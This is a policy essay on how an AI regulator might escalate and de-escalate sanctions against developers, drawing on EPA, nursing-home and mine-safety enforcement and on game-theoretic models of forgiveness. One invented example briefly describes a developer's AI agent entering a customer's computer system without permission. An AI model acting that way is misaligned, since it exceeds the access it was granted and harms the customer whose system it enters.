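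They then simulated a system that fined all violators alike. If total fines stayed the same, damage from pollution would rise by 164 percent. Keeping pollution at its actual level would require 519 percent more in fines. Escalation does better because plants with cheap remedies fix their problems while fines are still low, and the regulator can reserve heavy fines for plants that need a stronger incentive. In the researchers' working paper, doubling fines at the top level, for high-priority violators, cut pollution damage by less than 3 percent.

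These results come from a model, because the EPA never abolished escalation. They also depend on how much costs differ between plants. In a version of the working paper's model where all plants had the same costs, removing escalation raised pollution damage by only about 21 percent. Much of the benefit of escalation therefore seems to come from dealing with thousands of plants whose costs the regulator does not know. An AI regulator could study each developer's costs, so it should probably expect a smaller benefit.

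### How one fine affects other firms

A fine also influences companies that did not receive it. Shimshack and Ward found that one additional fine cut violations among all the mills in a state by about two-thirds over the following year, with the other mills responding almost as strongly as the one fined. They attribute this to mills not knowing how strict their regulator was and learning from how it treated their neighbours. The reduction shrank to about 27 percent in the second year, so a regulator cannot rely on its reputation for long.

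Formal notices and orders that carried no fine had no detectable effect. Paper mills measure their own discharges each month, so they learned little from a warning letter. A warning could be more useful to an AI developer that had disagreed with the regulator about what a rule required. The regulator should still include a deadline and say what it will do if the developer misses it.

The estimate is based on only 24 fines. A state that fined a mill may also have been getting tougher in ways the data did not capture, which could explain some of the improvement.

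The nursing-home study found almost no link between fear of penalties and compliance, but it compared managers who all worked under the same sanctions, whereas Shimshack and Ward compared periods before and after a visible event. Scholz (1997), in *Enforcement Policy and Corporate Misconduct*, reports a similar pattern in workplace safety. Plants became safer after a penalty, but its size made little difference. Scholz attributes this to penalties drawing busy managers' attention to dangers they had overlooked.

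A regulator could therefore get more from a moderate fine this year than from a huge one after a long court battle. But the fine still can't be trivial. When a developer knowingly skips a test to beat a competitor, the fine has to outweigh what the developer gained.

### Choosing where to inspect

A regulator has to find violations before it can escalate. It could inspect companies at random, which is fair and hard to predict, or let officials follow their suspicions, which may be more efficient but makes favouritism easier.

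*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) compared the two approaches in Gujarat, India. The researchers randomly chose half of a sample of 960 industrial plants, and the state's pollution regulator gave those plants extra inspections for two years. The regulator had to spread the extra visits randomly among them. Some of the 960 plants were also part of a separate experiment on private auditors.

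Inspections more than doubled, and inspectors cited many more plants for violations. But Duflo and colleagues reported in a 2014 working paper that compliance rose by only four percentage points, which could be due to chance, and that average pollution did not fall significantly. Most of the improvement came from plants near the legal limit. The regulator did not find any more of the extreme polluters, whose emissions were at least five times the limit.

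In the researchers' simulations, inspections cut pollution three times as much when officials chose which plants to visit as when the same number of inspections were assigned at random. Officials inspected half of the plants less than once a year but might visit those they expected to be dirtiest ten times. They still had poor information about which plants were polluting, and better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

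The regulator's penalties may also help explain why random inspections did so little. The regulator could close a plant by cutting off its water and electricity, typically for several weeks, but it largely reserved its major penalties for extreme polluters. A plant moderately over the limit could expect little more than a citation, so extra inspections that caught such plants were probably of limited use.

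An AI regulator should let its experts decide where to look and give them a penalty suited to what they are likely to find. It should also choose a small share of its checks at random. Officials who check only the companies they suspect will not discover that they have been suspecting the wrong one, and random checks make it harder to accuse them of pursuing a political enemy.

### The case for using sanctions

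In the 1990s, many American states cut back on inspections and fines and offered companies advice instead. Some officials described an enforcement action as a failure. The law professor Clifford Rechtschaffen thought the states were going too far. In *Deterrence vs. Cooperation and the Evolving Theory of Environmental Enforcement* (1998), he argued for a system based on deterrence that borrows the best features of cooperation, such as more help for companies that want to comply.

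According to Rechtschaffen (2000), deterrence works only if companies know they face a credible chance of detection and a swift, certain and appropriate penalty. Several states could not meet the first condition. *Competing Visions* cites a federal audit of New Mexico, which found that over a third of the major air-polluting plants had not been inspected in seven years. In Virginia, a 1996 audit for the state's legislature found that officials had failed to take meaningful action against persistent and serious violators.

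Rechtschaffen concludes that compliance suffers without meaningful sanctions, but concedes that there was relatively little evidence about programmes that offer advice. He therefore makes a stronger case against abandoning penalties than against offering advice alongside them.

The broadest review of the evidence suggests combining several approaches to deter corporate crime. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) pooled 58 studies of deterrence to compare new laws, punishment, regulatory policies such as inspections, and combinations of these. Punishment alone had no significant effect. Regulatory policies reduced offending by companies, but not consistently across types of study. Only combinations had a consistent effect on both companies and individuals.

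The researchers saw this as support for approaches like Braithwaite's pyramid. But "corporate crime" covers very different kinds of conduct, and a finding that combinations work leaves open which combination to use and in what order. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which catalogues such reviews, rates its confidence in this review as low.

### What should trigger a tougher response

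Before they escalate, officials should consider how much harm the breach did or could have done, whether the company meant to break the rule, whether it hid the breach, and whether it had done the same thing before.

An AI regulator should judge the *severity* of a violation partly by the harm it could have caused, as the EPA does when it sets fines. If thieves could easily have copied a dangerous model's weights, the regulator should respond even if nobody tried to.

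*Intent* is harder to establish. Officials can ask what the company knew at the time, for example whether safety staff objected to a release and who overruled them. A developer that made a reasonable judgement and turned out to be wrong needs a correction, while one that knew the rule and decided that breaking it was worth the consequences needs a penalty.

Regulators should often treat concealment as more serious than the original breach, because a false report makes every other report from that company less reliable. A developer that hides a fault should always end up worse off than one that admits the same fault. Otherwise, admitting faults would be foolish.

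A repeated fault matters most when the company had already agreed to correct it. Three late documents from three different teams may only mean the company is disorganised. Old violations should count for less over time, particularly if the managers and the models have changed.

A regulator could use starting points like these, where the law allows them:

| What officials find | First response | If the company does not fix it or does it again |
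|---|---|---|
| A late or incomplete document that does not affect safety | A telephone call and a new deadline | A daily penalty |
| An honest mistake with limited risk | A written correction plan and a follow-up check | A fine and closer scrutiny |
| A deliberate breach to save time or money | A fine larger than the gain, and closer scrutiny | A hold on the next release |
| A false statement or hidden evidence | A formal investigation, a fine and outside checks on related claims | Suspension of the models concerned |
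| A credible risk of severe, irreversible harm | An immediate restriction, whoever is at fault | Withdrawal of the model |

These factors can conflict, as they did in OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. The incident was serious, but there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI intended it. The AI Office's formal request for information was a proportionate step while the facts were uncertain. A false answer would be a reason to escalate several steps, even if the break-in proved to be an accident.

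### How large, how public and how fast

A penalty for a deliberate breach has to be larger than the gain from it. The EPA starts with the company's economic benefit and adds an amount for the seriousness of the violation. The penalty also has to rise as the chance of detection falls. If skipping a test saves €10 million and officials catch half of such cases, the fine has to exceed €20 million.

Closer scrutiny can replace part of a fine, as in Harrington's model. Suppose a developer caught skipping the test also faces a year of extra checks, which cost it €10 million in staff time and slower releases. A fine of €12 million is then enough to deter skipping, because the two together cost €22 million, or €11 million on average. Unlike a fine, the extra checks also give officials information.

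When regulators escalate, smaller steps are usually better. Officials sometimes mistake an accident for bad faith, and Scholz argues that moderate penalties make it easier to restore cooperation after such a mistake. Moderate penalties also let the regulator threaten harsher ones later. Economists call this marginal deterrence. If a regulator punishes a small offence as harshly as a large one, a company that has committed the small one has less reason not to commit the large one.

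Whether a regulator should publicize a step depends on the step's purpose. A fine influences other companies only if they hear about it, so the regulator should publish the penalty and the facts behind it. It should normally keep early warnings private, which gives the company a reason to settle before the matter becomes public. If other developers could have the same fault, officials can describe it to them without naming the company. They should keep details of a security weakness confidential until the company has fixed it.

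But officials should not count on secrecy. The EPA once kept an internal watch list, meant as a management tool, of high-priority violators that were slow to fix their problems. Reporters obtained the list under freedom-of-information law and published it, and being on it became a punishment as local politicians and environmental groups took notice. A regulator should decide what it would say if a private warning leaked, and leave out of the warning anything that would be unfair to the company if made public.

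AI regulators most need to improve on environmental agencies by acting faster. Shimshack and Ward found that regulators took more than five months on average to fine a mill after a violation. In that time, an AI developer could replace the model, and the managers responsible could move on to other work. The EPA set deadlines for itself and for high-priority violators. An AI regulator could promise to tell a company within a week whether a fault was serious, and to choose its next step within a month. A fine might take longer because the company needs time to defend itself, but closer checks and a correction plan can start while the case continues.

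### When gradual escalation is too dangerous

A regulator that escalates step by step learns from a company's violations, so it must be able to tolerate them. In the numerical example, the firm broke the rules in 69 percent of rounds. That might be acceptable if each violation made a river slightly dirtier, but not if one violation could mean the release of a model that helps someone build a biological weapon.

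The theory itself supports this objection. *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen, 2001) shows that sorting firms by their record has no advantage when the aim is full compliance. A firm in the lenient group will comply every time only if the average fine there is at least as high as the cost of complying. The threat of being moved to the strict group does not help, because a firm that always complies will never enter it. In the example, even with a fine of 300, the regulator would have to inspect the firm in two-thirds of all rounds.

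A larger fine would not solve the problem either, because a company cannot pay more than it owns and a fine does not undo the harm. Scholz suggests deciding how closely to watch a company based partly on whether the harm is reversible and how far public monitoring could reduce it. He gives drug approval as an example of making companies look for harms before a product goes on sale.

An AI regulator should therefore divide a developer's duties into two kinds. It can escalate gradually over problems with reports and documentation, and over faults that the developer can correct after release. For the few duties where one failure could be catastrophic, such as protecting the weights of a dangerous model, officials should check compliance before the developer takes the risky step. A developer with a good record can face fewer questions about its paperwork, but should still have to pass these checks.

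Checks will sometimes fail, so the regulator also needs to know when to skip the lower rungs of its ladder. It should do so if any of these conditions holds:

- Severe and irreversible harm could occur before a gentler step would take effect.
- The company has deceived officials about a serious risk, or destroyed evidence of one.
- The company refuses access that officials urgently need to assess a serious risk.
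- The company has disobeyed an order that is already in force.

In the first case, officials should restrict the model without waiting to decide who was at fault. The restriction is meant to protect people, so it can rest on weaker evidence than a punishment, provided it is short and an independent body reviews it soon. Suppose a two-week hold on a model would cost its developer and customers €100 million, and a catastrophe would cost €50 billion. The hold is worthwhile if it has more than a 0.2 percent chance of preventing the catastrophe.

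Nobody can estimate such chances precisely, and an official who took this sum literally could justify stopping almost any release. The law should require specific evidence, such as a test result or a known theft, and end the hold unless officials can justify extending it. ARI's proposed 72-hour emergency order follows the same logic.

When officials skip early enforcement steps, they should still use the mildest measure that stops the danger, and keep harsher ones for a company that obstructs them. A company that has already lost its right to sell a model has much less reason to help officials find stolen copies or warn them about related faults.

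### Announcing the exceptions in advance

A developer that expects the regulator to escalate gradually may see a sudden suspension as a betrayal. The regulator can reduce this risk by publishing the conditions for skipping rungs in advance, as the EPA did for high priority violators. General phrases such as "serious risk" are not enough, so the regulator should add worked examples, including some that would not qualify. For instance, the theft of a dangerous model's weights would lead to immediate restrictions, but a failed safety test would not if the company reported it promptly and the model was still securely contained.

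The announcement should also name who can order an emergency measure, how long it can last and who will review it. Officials could then rehearse a case with each developer to find practical problems, such as an out-of-date telephone number or a model that engineers cannot switch off without disabling a hospital's software.

When the conditions for escalation are clear, a company may do everything short of meeting them. Rechtschaffen opposes policies that automatically rule out sanctions, partly because they limit officials' discretion. The regulator should therefore present its examples as starting points, say that it may act on a comparable danger it did not foresee, and promise to explain any departure from the examples. It should list only measures that it has the legal power and staff to carry out. If officials announce an immediate suspension but then need three weeks to find a lawyer,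 developers will take the other listed measures less seriously.

### Enforcement with only five firms

Twenty-three authorities regulated the 217 paper mills, an average of about nine mills each. Mills in such small groups could easily follow what happened to one another, and AI developers can too. The Clean Air Act results are harder to apply to AI because they depend on thousands of plants with different costs.

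With only five developers, the regulator can inspect them all, but it still has to choose which of their claims to test. The Gujarat experiment suggests leaving most of that choice to expert staff. If the regulator put a developer under heightened scrutiny, everyone would notice. Customers and investors would probably react, so the status alone might hurt the company more than a fine. A one-month suspension would also send customers to the four competitors. Officials should therefore start with smaller steps than they would use against one factory among thousands. They should also be wary of complaints from competitors, who would profit from a suspension.

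Mistakes also matter more. Cason and Gangadharan discuss a model with a third group for habitual offenders, which no firm can leave. This group can greatly reduce violations if inspectors never make mistakes, but if they sometimes accuse innocent firms, every firm eventually ends up in it. Officials who regulate AI will make such mistakes because experts disagree about what counts as safe, and wrongly classifying one developer would affect a fifth of the industry.

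Officials should write down the reasons for each decision and compare them with earlier cases before escalating, because five companies are too few for statistics to show whether they are being treated consistently. If officials treat two similar faults differently, they should be able to point to a difference in harm, intent, concealment or repetition that explains it.

Having few firms does make it easier for the regulator to tolerate some violations in return for better compliance elsewhere. *Regulatory dealing* offers this kind of bargain as an alternative to Harrington's explanation of why firms comply when penalties are weak. A developer has many duties and meets the same officials repeatedly, so the officials could accept a late report if its engineers were busy fixing a security weakness. But outsiders could not easily tell such a bargain from favouritism. Officials should record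 what they overlooked, what they received in return and when the arrangement ends, and offer similar terms to the other four developers.

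## Deciding when to step back down

A regulator that has become stricter with a company also has to decide when to stop. If strict treatment continues whatever the company does, the company gains nothing by paying for reforms, as Cason and Gangadharan's experiment suggested. But if one good inspection is enough to end it, the company may learn to comply only while officials are watching. Two American programmes, one for nursing homes and one for mines, have struggled with this problem for decades.

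### Nursing homes that improved and relapsed

American regulators can fine a nursing home, refuse to pay for its new residents, or expel it from Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes that many homes rely on for much of their income. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied these penalties at 74 homes with poor records. Its report, *Nursing Homes* (1999), describes a "yo-yo" pattern. The regulator announced a penalty when inspectors found a serious fault, then withdrew it because the home corrected the fault before the penalty took effect. A later inspection found new problems. Of 176 notices that payments for new residents would stop, 97 never took effect. Sixty-nine of the 74 homes fell out of compliance again and faced another round of possible penalties.

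An owner could profit from this cycle. Suppose a home saves $10,000 a month by employing too few nurses, and restores its staffing for only two months after each yearly inspection. It keeps $100,000 a year and pays no penalty. A back-dated fine would remove the gain, because the home would still owe it after correcting the fault. At $350 a day, a typical rate in the early 2000s, 300 days of poor care would cost the home $105,000, if inspectors could prove when the poor care began. But homes could postpone payment for years by appealing. The regulator had collected only 37 of the 115 fines it imposed on the homes GAO studied.

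Even expulsion did not reliably end the cycle. Three of the six homes that the regulator expelled and then readmitted relapsed. One Texas home returned under the same owner after about six months, and within five months of its return inspectors found it harming residents again. The regulator could have required up to 180 days of good conduct before readmitting a home, but it required only 15 to 60. It also told inspectors to ignore a readmitted home's earlier record when deciding whether to class it as a poor performer.

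GAO had chosen homes with bad histories, so its figures do not describe the whole industry. When it returned to 63 of them for *Nursing Homes* (2007), almost half were still moving in and out of compliance, and eight had done so seven times or more. By then the regulator had introduced "immediate" sanctions for repeat offenders, but only the notice was immediate, and many homes still had a month or more to escape the penalty. Under this policy, a single routine inspection without a serious fault cleared a home's record. A home could also avoid an immediate sanction by failing to correct its previous serious fault, because the policy required a period of compliance between one serious fault and the next.

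### The record of Special Focus Facilities

Since the late 1990s, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs both insurance programmes, has put some of the worst nursing homes into a Special Focus Facility programme. State officials choose them from a list of homes with the worst inspection scores. Inspectors visit at least every six months, about twice as often as usual, and CMS is supposed to increase penalties if serious faults continue. A home graduates after two consecutive good inspections, provided complaint investigations find nothing serious in the meantime.

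The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Special Focus Facility Program Nursing Homes, 2013–2022* (2025) followed 645 homes, of which 495 graduated from the programme and 71 closed or lost their public funding. The median stay was 16 months. The same office found, in *CMS's Special Focus Facility Program for Nursing Homes Has Not Yielded Lasting Improvements* (2025), that 64 percent of graduates had another serious fault within three years. Seventeen homes re-entered the programme. One state agency said that some homes had focused on leaving the programme quickly.

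The 64 percent figure probably overstates the programme's failure, because ordinary nursing homes have serious faults too. In the late 1990s, GAO found that a single round of inspections had turned up harm or serious danger to residents in more than a quarter of American nursing homes. The timing of the relapses is more useful for designing an exit rule. About a third of graduates had a serious fault within the first year and nearly two-thirds within three years, so a one-year watch would have missed about half of those that relapsed.

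The programme relied heavily on fines, which do not oblige a home to change how it operates. One home received 11 fines in a little over three years and no other penalty. CMS did not impose a tougher response to a repeated fault in a quarter of the cases where its own policy required one. State officials thought that correction plans helped more, especially plans that made a home find the underlying cause of a fault. Homes that kept their improvements also provided about 20 minutes more nursing care per resident per day than homes that relapsed. Extra nurses may have improved care, or better-funded owners may have paid for both the nurses and other improvements.

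CMS has made the programme harder to leave. Since 2022, a home has needed two inspections with no more than 12 faults each, none of them serious, and CMS monitors it for three years after it leaves. CMS's *Revisions to the Special Focus Facility (SFF) Program* (2026) tells inspectors to make the timing of visits as unpredictable as possible. It also tells states to consider residents' falls, instead of staffing, when choosing homes for the programme. This change is questionable because the memo links to an inspector general's report which found that homes had failed to report 43 percent of falls that put Medicare residents in hospital with major injuries. A home that hides falls could therefore look safer than one that reports them. CMS also rejected the HHS Office of Inspector General's advice to use more non-financial penalties and to consider who owns a home, and the office had closed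 both recommendations as unimplemented by June 2026.

CMS's *Special Focus Facility (SFF) Program* (2026) listed 87 nursing homes in August. Inspectors had visited 65 since they entered the programme, and 35 of those had failed to meet the exit criteria at their latest inspection. Fourteen had been in the programme for two years or more. Two homes that graduated earlier in 2026 were already candidates to return, though their scores could still reflect old faults.

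The programme has 88 places, so a home normally enters only when another leaves. One Arizona home had been a candidate for 139 months. A small AI regulator could face similar pressure to release one developer because it needed the staff to watch another.

Regulators can also be too lenient with companies that have good records. Kauffman (2026) reported in *Ten Iowa care facilities cited for abuse have federal 'gold trophy' status* that inspectors cited ten homes for resident-abuse violations in 2025 and 2026, and all ten were eligible for shorter inspections. Regulators should be able to end such a privilege as soon as new evidence warrants it.

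### The mine regulator's pattern of violations

The Mine Act of 1977 gave the Mine Safety and Health Administration a severe sanction for mines with a "pattern of violations". After the agency notifies a mine of the pattern, inspectors who find another serious violation within 90 days must order miners out of the affected area until the operator fixes the violation. Further serious violations lead to the same order. These orders can stop production, and ProPublica reported that the agency's powers could extend to shutting a mine down.

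For decades the agency gave mines a way to avoid this treatment. It screened their records, sent a warning letter to those with a potential pattern, and gave them time to improve before issuing a formal notice. It generally counted only violations that had become final, so an operator could delay the process by contesting them. Five screenings in three years produced an initial list of 89 mines, according to Claims Journal (2010). Yet an audit by the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2010) concluded that the agency had not successfully used the power in 32 years, as HuffPost reported. The agency also had not checked whether mines carried out their improvement plans.

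Limited capacity seems to have affected which mines received attention. International Coal News reported that officials had wrongly removed ten mines from the list. In March 2009, the head of coal enforcement had told district managers to each select at most one mine per field office and three in total. A mine's treatment could therefore depend on how many other dangerous mines were nearby.

On 5 April 2010, an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The Department of Labor (2010) disclosed that the screening program had omitted eight citations against the mine because it did not count one category of final orders with unpaid penalties. If the program had included those citations, the mine would very likely have received a warning letter. Insurance Journal (2010) reported that the agency's director said the error had not affected the accident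 because the mine had improved even without the warning. If the mine had improved, its citation record was a poor guide to the remaining danger.

Nobody can know whether a letter would have prevented the explosion, and the agency's failure to follow up on improvement plans gives some reason to doubt that it would have. But officials discovered the error only after the deaths. They might have found it earlier by comparing the computer's results with the original records for a few mines near the threshold.

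A correct calculation can still mislead if the company supplies bad data. Safety+Health's *MSHA puts two former Massey mines on potential POV notice* describes two other mines that received no warning after the November 2010 screening. Auditors later found that the mines had not reported or had misreported 24 injuries, which led to 1,125 lost working days. The agency then sent both mines warning notices.

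In 2013, the agency abolished the warning stage and allowed itself to count violations that operators were still contesting. A mine could no longer avoid sanctions by improving briefly after a warning letter or by filing appeals. The drawback is that a mine could face a costly sanction over citations it later overturned.

A pattern notice ends if an inspection of the entire mine finds no serious violations, or if inspectors issue no withdrawal order in the first 90 days. An operator can request the full inspection, but the agency does not announce the date. This makes it hard to prepare just for the inspection, but the standard may be too strict. Suppose inspectors examine 200 things in a large mine and each has an independent 1 percent chance of revealing a serious violation. This fairly careful mine would have only a 13 percent chance of passing. A regulator that wants companies to work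 toward release should require good performance on the faults that led to the sanction, and demand perfection, if at all, only on the few faults that could cause a catastrophe.

### Ritualism

In *Regulating Aged Care*, the Braithwaites and Makkai use the term ritualism for complying with rules without pursuing their purpose. They adapted the idea from the sociologist Robert Merton, who described people who follow accepted procedures but lose sight of the goals. Ritualism need not involve lying. If inspectors ask for better care plans, a home may write excellent plans while its nurses spend less time with residents, leaving the residents worse off.

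AI developers can easily fall into the same habit because so much of their regulation concerns documents. A company could publish a safety framework, write a risk assessment for every model and collect the required signatures, yet never let an assessment affect a release. Officials should ask for examples of test results that delayed a launch, changed a model or stopped a project. If 30 assessments in a row changed nothing, the company may have been unusually careful beforehand, but officials should check whether anyone with authority read the assessments.

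Regulators should also check whether a developer gives its safety teams less staff time and computing power once scrutiny ends. These resources are the closest equivalent to nursing hours. Spending alone proves little, since a large team can be busy producing paperwork. Regulators could choose several engineers, ask each how the company handled a recent fault, and compare their accounts with the company's written procedure and its internal messages.

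A developer that looks seriously for problems will usually find some, so an incident log with no entries after a busy year is a reason for officials to look more closely. A rise in reported faults after a correction plan begins may be a good sign. If officials ease oversight only for companies with empty logs, they will encourage companies not to record faults.

### Rules for leaving closer scrutiny

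The regulator should set a minimum period of scrutiny at the start, long enough for the conditions that caused the fault to recur. Three months might be enough for a late document. A company that skipped a test to meet a launch date should remain under scrutiny through another major launch, because the regulator learns little in quiet months about how the company behaves under pressure. Officials should also have a deadline to release the company, take tougher action, or explain in writing why they need more time. Otherwise a developer could remain under scrutiny for years, as some nursing homes have, without reforming or losing its right to operate.

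Good conduct should shorten future scrutiny but should not cancel a fine for past misconduct. If correcting a fault cancelled the fine, a developer could break the rule until officials noticed, as the nursing homes did.

Before easing oversight of a company, officials need tests that it cannot rehearse. They should choose the dates and samples themselves, and some of the evidence should come from outside the company. A longer series of tests also better distinguishes careless developers from careful ones. Suppose a careless developer has a 30 percent chance of failing each check and a careful one has a 3 percent chance. If the results are independent, the careless developer passes two checks in a row 49 percent of the time, but six in a row only 12 percent of the time. The careful developer passes six 83 percent of the time. After a minor failure, officials could add another check instead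 of restarting the process, so that one error does not keep a reformed company under stricter oversight.

Release should begin with probation, during which the regulator withdraws the extra checks but can restore them quickly, without a new warning, if the same fault returns. Based on the nursing-home figures, an old fault should probably count against a developer for about three years, though the most intrusive checks need not last that long. Officials can ease off sooner on matters where they have learned enough. Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (3)* describes how energy regulators in the Chinese province of Jiangsu began with formal, coercive enforcement, then became more flexible once they understood firms' behaviour and plans.

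If the regulator announced the escalation, it should announce the release just as clearly. CMS names graduates for three years, which gives them credit and warns families about their past. A notice about a developer should state what officials checked, what the company changed and how long probation will last. It should not call the company's models safe, since a test of incident reporting provides little evidence of their safety.

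### One developer over eighteen months

In this invented example, a developer must report serious incidents within 15 days of discovering them. One of its AI agents enters a customer's computer system without permission, and the company reports this 25 days late. The table counts months from that report.

| Month | Trigger | Response | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | A late report, with no sign of concealment | Written warning and correction plan | Six months of punctual reports and one surprise check of the incident log |
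| **4** | A second late report, which a manager deliberately delayed | Fine of €10 million | Payment, which later good conduct does not cancel |
| **5** | The company's own correction plan has failed | Outside checks | At least six months, six passed checks and punctual reporting through a major launch |
| **12** | The company has met the conditions for ending outside checks | Public release on probation | Six months without a serious reporting fault and two passed surprise checks |
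| **18** | The company has completed probation | Ordinary oversight | The old faults stop counting at month 36 |

Officials learn that lawyers delayed the first report while arguing over its wording. Under the correction plan, one named manager may send a report without the lawyers' approval. The incident caused little harm and the company answered questions candidly, so a warning is enough.

In month 4, the company reports another incident 20 days late. Internal messages show that the manager had a report ready but agreed to wait until after a product launch. Officials estimate that the delay was worth €4 million to the company and that they would discover about half of such delays. A fine must therefore exceed €8 million to deter another delay, so officials set it at €10 million.

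The company then agrees to outside checks. The regulator chooses a reviewer, paid by the company, who reads the incident log and related messages and interviews engineers on unannounced dates. The reviewer also runs a surprise drill, giving an engineer a mock incident and timing how long it takes the manager who files reports to hear about it. If a check revealed a hidden incident, officials would open a formal investigation and delay release until they had resolved it. In Europe, these arrangements could become binding commitments under the AI Act.

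In month 9, the reviewer finds that engineers filed a minor incident under the wrong heading. The engineers had discussed it openly and correct it the same day, so officials add only one check, which moves the earliest release from month 11 to month 12. The best evidence of reform comes in month 10, when the company discovers a serious incident three days before a major launch and reports it the next day, even though it loses a customer as a result.

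The regulator announces the release in month 12 and ends the monthly checks. If the company deliberately files late again during probation, outside checks will resume immediately and it will face a larger fine. The company passes two surprise checks and returns to ordinary oversight in month 18. If a manager holds back another report in month 30, the regulator will start with a fine, because the company has already had its warning.

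## Keeping one misreading from starting a cycle of retaliation

In the invented case, officials had internal messages showing that a manager delayed the second report on purpose. They will often have no such proof. A safety test can give different results on different days, an engineer can send the wrong file, and an official can misunderstand a technical document. Under tit-for-tat, one such mistake can turn two parties against each other even when both want to cooperate.

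### How the echo starts

Suppose the firm and the agency in Scholz's game both play tit-for-tat. In round 2 the firm complies, but the agency concludes from a faulty measurement that the firm evaded.

| Round | Firm | Agency | Firm's cost | Pollution prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Complies | Lenient | $2 million | 100 tons |
| **2** | Complies, but appears to evade | Lenient | $2 million | 100 tons |
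| **3** | Complies | Strict | $4 million | 125 tons |
| **4** | Evades | Lenient | $1 million | 50 tons |
| **5** | Complies | Strict | $4 million | 125 tons |
| **6** | Evades | Lenient | $1 million | 50 tons |

The agency is strict in round 3 because it wrongly believes the firm evaded the rules in round 2. The firm has done nothing wrong, so it retaliates by evading them in round 4. By then the agency has seen the firm comply in round 3 and become lenient again, so the evasion looks unprovoked, and each side thinks it is only responding to the other.

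The two sides keep taking turns retaliating until one makes another mistake. If that side overlooks a hostile move, both go back to cooperating. If it sees hostility where there was none, both become hostile at the same time and the legal battle begins.

To find the long-run result, suppose each side has the same small chance, e, of misreading the other's move in any round, whichever move it was. Rounds in which both sides misread are rare and do not change the result.

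- Mutual cooperation ends if either side misreads the other, which has a chance of about 2e per round. The two then start taking turns.
- Taking turns gives way to mutual cooperation with a chance of about e, and to the legal battle with the same chance.
- The legal battle ends if either side mistakes hostility for cooperation, again with a chance of about 2e. The two then go back to taking turns.

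In the long run, the pair must enter mutual cooperation as often as they leave it. If they spend a share x of their time cooperating and a share y taking turns, then 2e × x = e × y, so y is twice x. By the same reasoning, y is twice the share they spend in the legal battle. They therefore spend a quarter of their time cooperating, half taking turns and a quarter in the legal battle. The time spent taking turns is split equally between harassment and opportunism, so each of the four outcomes in Scholz's table occurs a quarter of the time.

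The firm's average cost is (2 + 4 + 1 + 3)/4, or $2.5 million instead of $2 million. The agency prevents an average of (100 + 125 + 50 + 75)/4, or 87.5 tons instead of 100. *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) gives the same average for any two tit-for-tat players who make errors.

The error rate cancels out of the calculation, so more careful officials only delay the damage. If each side misreads 1 percent of moves, the first mistake comes after about 50 rounds on average. That takes about 50 years if rounds are yearly inspections, but about a year if the two sides deal with each other weekly.

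Errors are worse when they go in only one direction. Herrera and Kydd (2023) point out in *Don't Look Back in Anger* that if cooperation sometimes turns into hostility by mistake but the reverse never happens, a second error leaves tit-for-tat players fighting forever. Suspicious officials and defensive lawyers probably err mostly toward hostility.

### Forgiving some apparent breaches

Generous tit-for-tat, which Per Molander analysed in 1985, stops the cycle of retaliation by ignoring some hostile moves at random. In simulations by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund (1992), summarised by Patrick Grim, it displaced ordinary tit-for-tat once players made errors. People seem to respond to it too. *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction* (Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar) found that errors reduced cooperation with a partner who played strict tit-for-tat, and that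 generosity could overcome this.

The agency cannot forgive too often, or the firm will do better by evading. Let g be the chance that the agency forgives an apparent evasion, and suppose the firm is patient, so that w is close to 1. If the firm evades once, it gains t − r now and has a 1 − g chance of losing r − s in the next round. Complying is better if g is below 1 − (t − r)/(r − s). If the firm evades forever, it gets t when the agency forgives and p when it does not. Complying is better than that if g is below (r − p)/(t − p). The limit is therefore:

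g < the smaller of 1 − (t − r)/(r − s) and (r − p)/(t − p)

With Scholz's payoffs, both expressions equal 1/2, so the agency can forgive up to half of apparent evasions. It must forgive fewer when the firm is less patient, because the punishment comes later than the gain. If w is 0.8, the limit falls to 37.5 percent.

If the agency forgives just under half of apparent evasions, the cycle of retaliation is much shorter. Against a tit-for-tat firm, each misreading by the agency then leads on average to about one strict round and one round of evasion. Over those rounds, the firm pays an extra $1 million and the agency loses 25 tons. Under ordinary tit-for-tat, the two sides lose that much every two rounds until another error occurs.

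The drawback is that nearly half of real evasions also go unpunished. Boyd and Mathew's (2021) model suggests that a regulator that often makes mistakes can safely forgive less. The highest safe rate of forgiveness fell from about 60 percent when misreadings were rare to below 40 percent when they were common. An honest partner gains less from complying if it will often be punished anyway, so evasion becomes more tempting.

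A public authority also can't decide whom to punish by tossing a coin, but it could respond to every unclear breach at about half strength. If the developer responds in proportion, each reaction is smaller than the last and the dispute fades.

### Accepting a penalty after a real mistake

In contrite tit-for-tat, a player that defects by mistake accepts one round of punishment and keeps cooperating. The rule relies on "good standing", which a player loses by defecting without provocation and regains by cooperating. Punishing a player in bad standing does not affect the punisher's own standing, so nobody may retaliate for it.

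Suppose a software fault makes the firm miss an obligation. The firm saves $1 million that round, spends $4 million complying under strict enforcement in the next, and then returns to spending $2 million. Overall, the firm loses $1 million and the agency loses 25 tons. These losses are about the same as under generous tit-for-tat, but the agency doesn't have to let any evasion go unpunished. In *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Wu and Axelrod (1995) concluded that generosity works best against players who have not adapted to errors, while contrition restores cooperation quickly without inviting exploitation.

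Contrition fails if the two sides disagree about what happened. In the table above, the firm complied in round 2 and has nothing to be contrite about. It regards the punishment as unprovoked and retaliates, and the two sides keep retaliating as they would under ordinary tit-for-tat. Boerlijst and colleagues reached this result in the 1990s. It is important for AI because a developer and a regulator may sincerely disagree about whether a test was adequate.

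Herrera and Kydd ran a computer tournament to look for strategies that could cope with such disagreements. Nine strategies played each other in games of 200 rounds, with a 10 percent chance of a mistaken move and a 10 percent chance that one side would misperceive a cooperative move. Mutual cooperation was worth 5 points a round and mutual defection 2. Two contrite players averaged only 2.17 points with each other, while two players using a new strategy, Don't Look Back in Anger, averaged 3.89. This strategy normally retaliates when the other side exploits it, but it returns to cooperation without waiting for an apology after two rounds of mutual punishment, or when the exploitation came right after its own gain.

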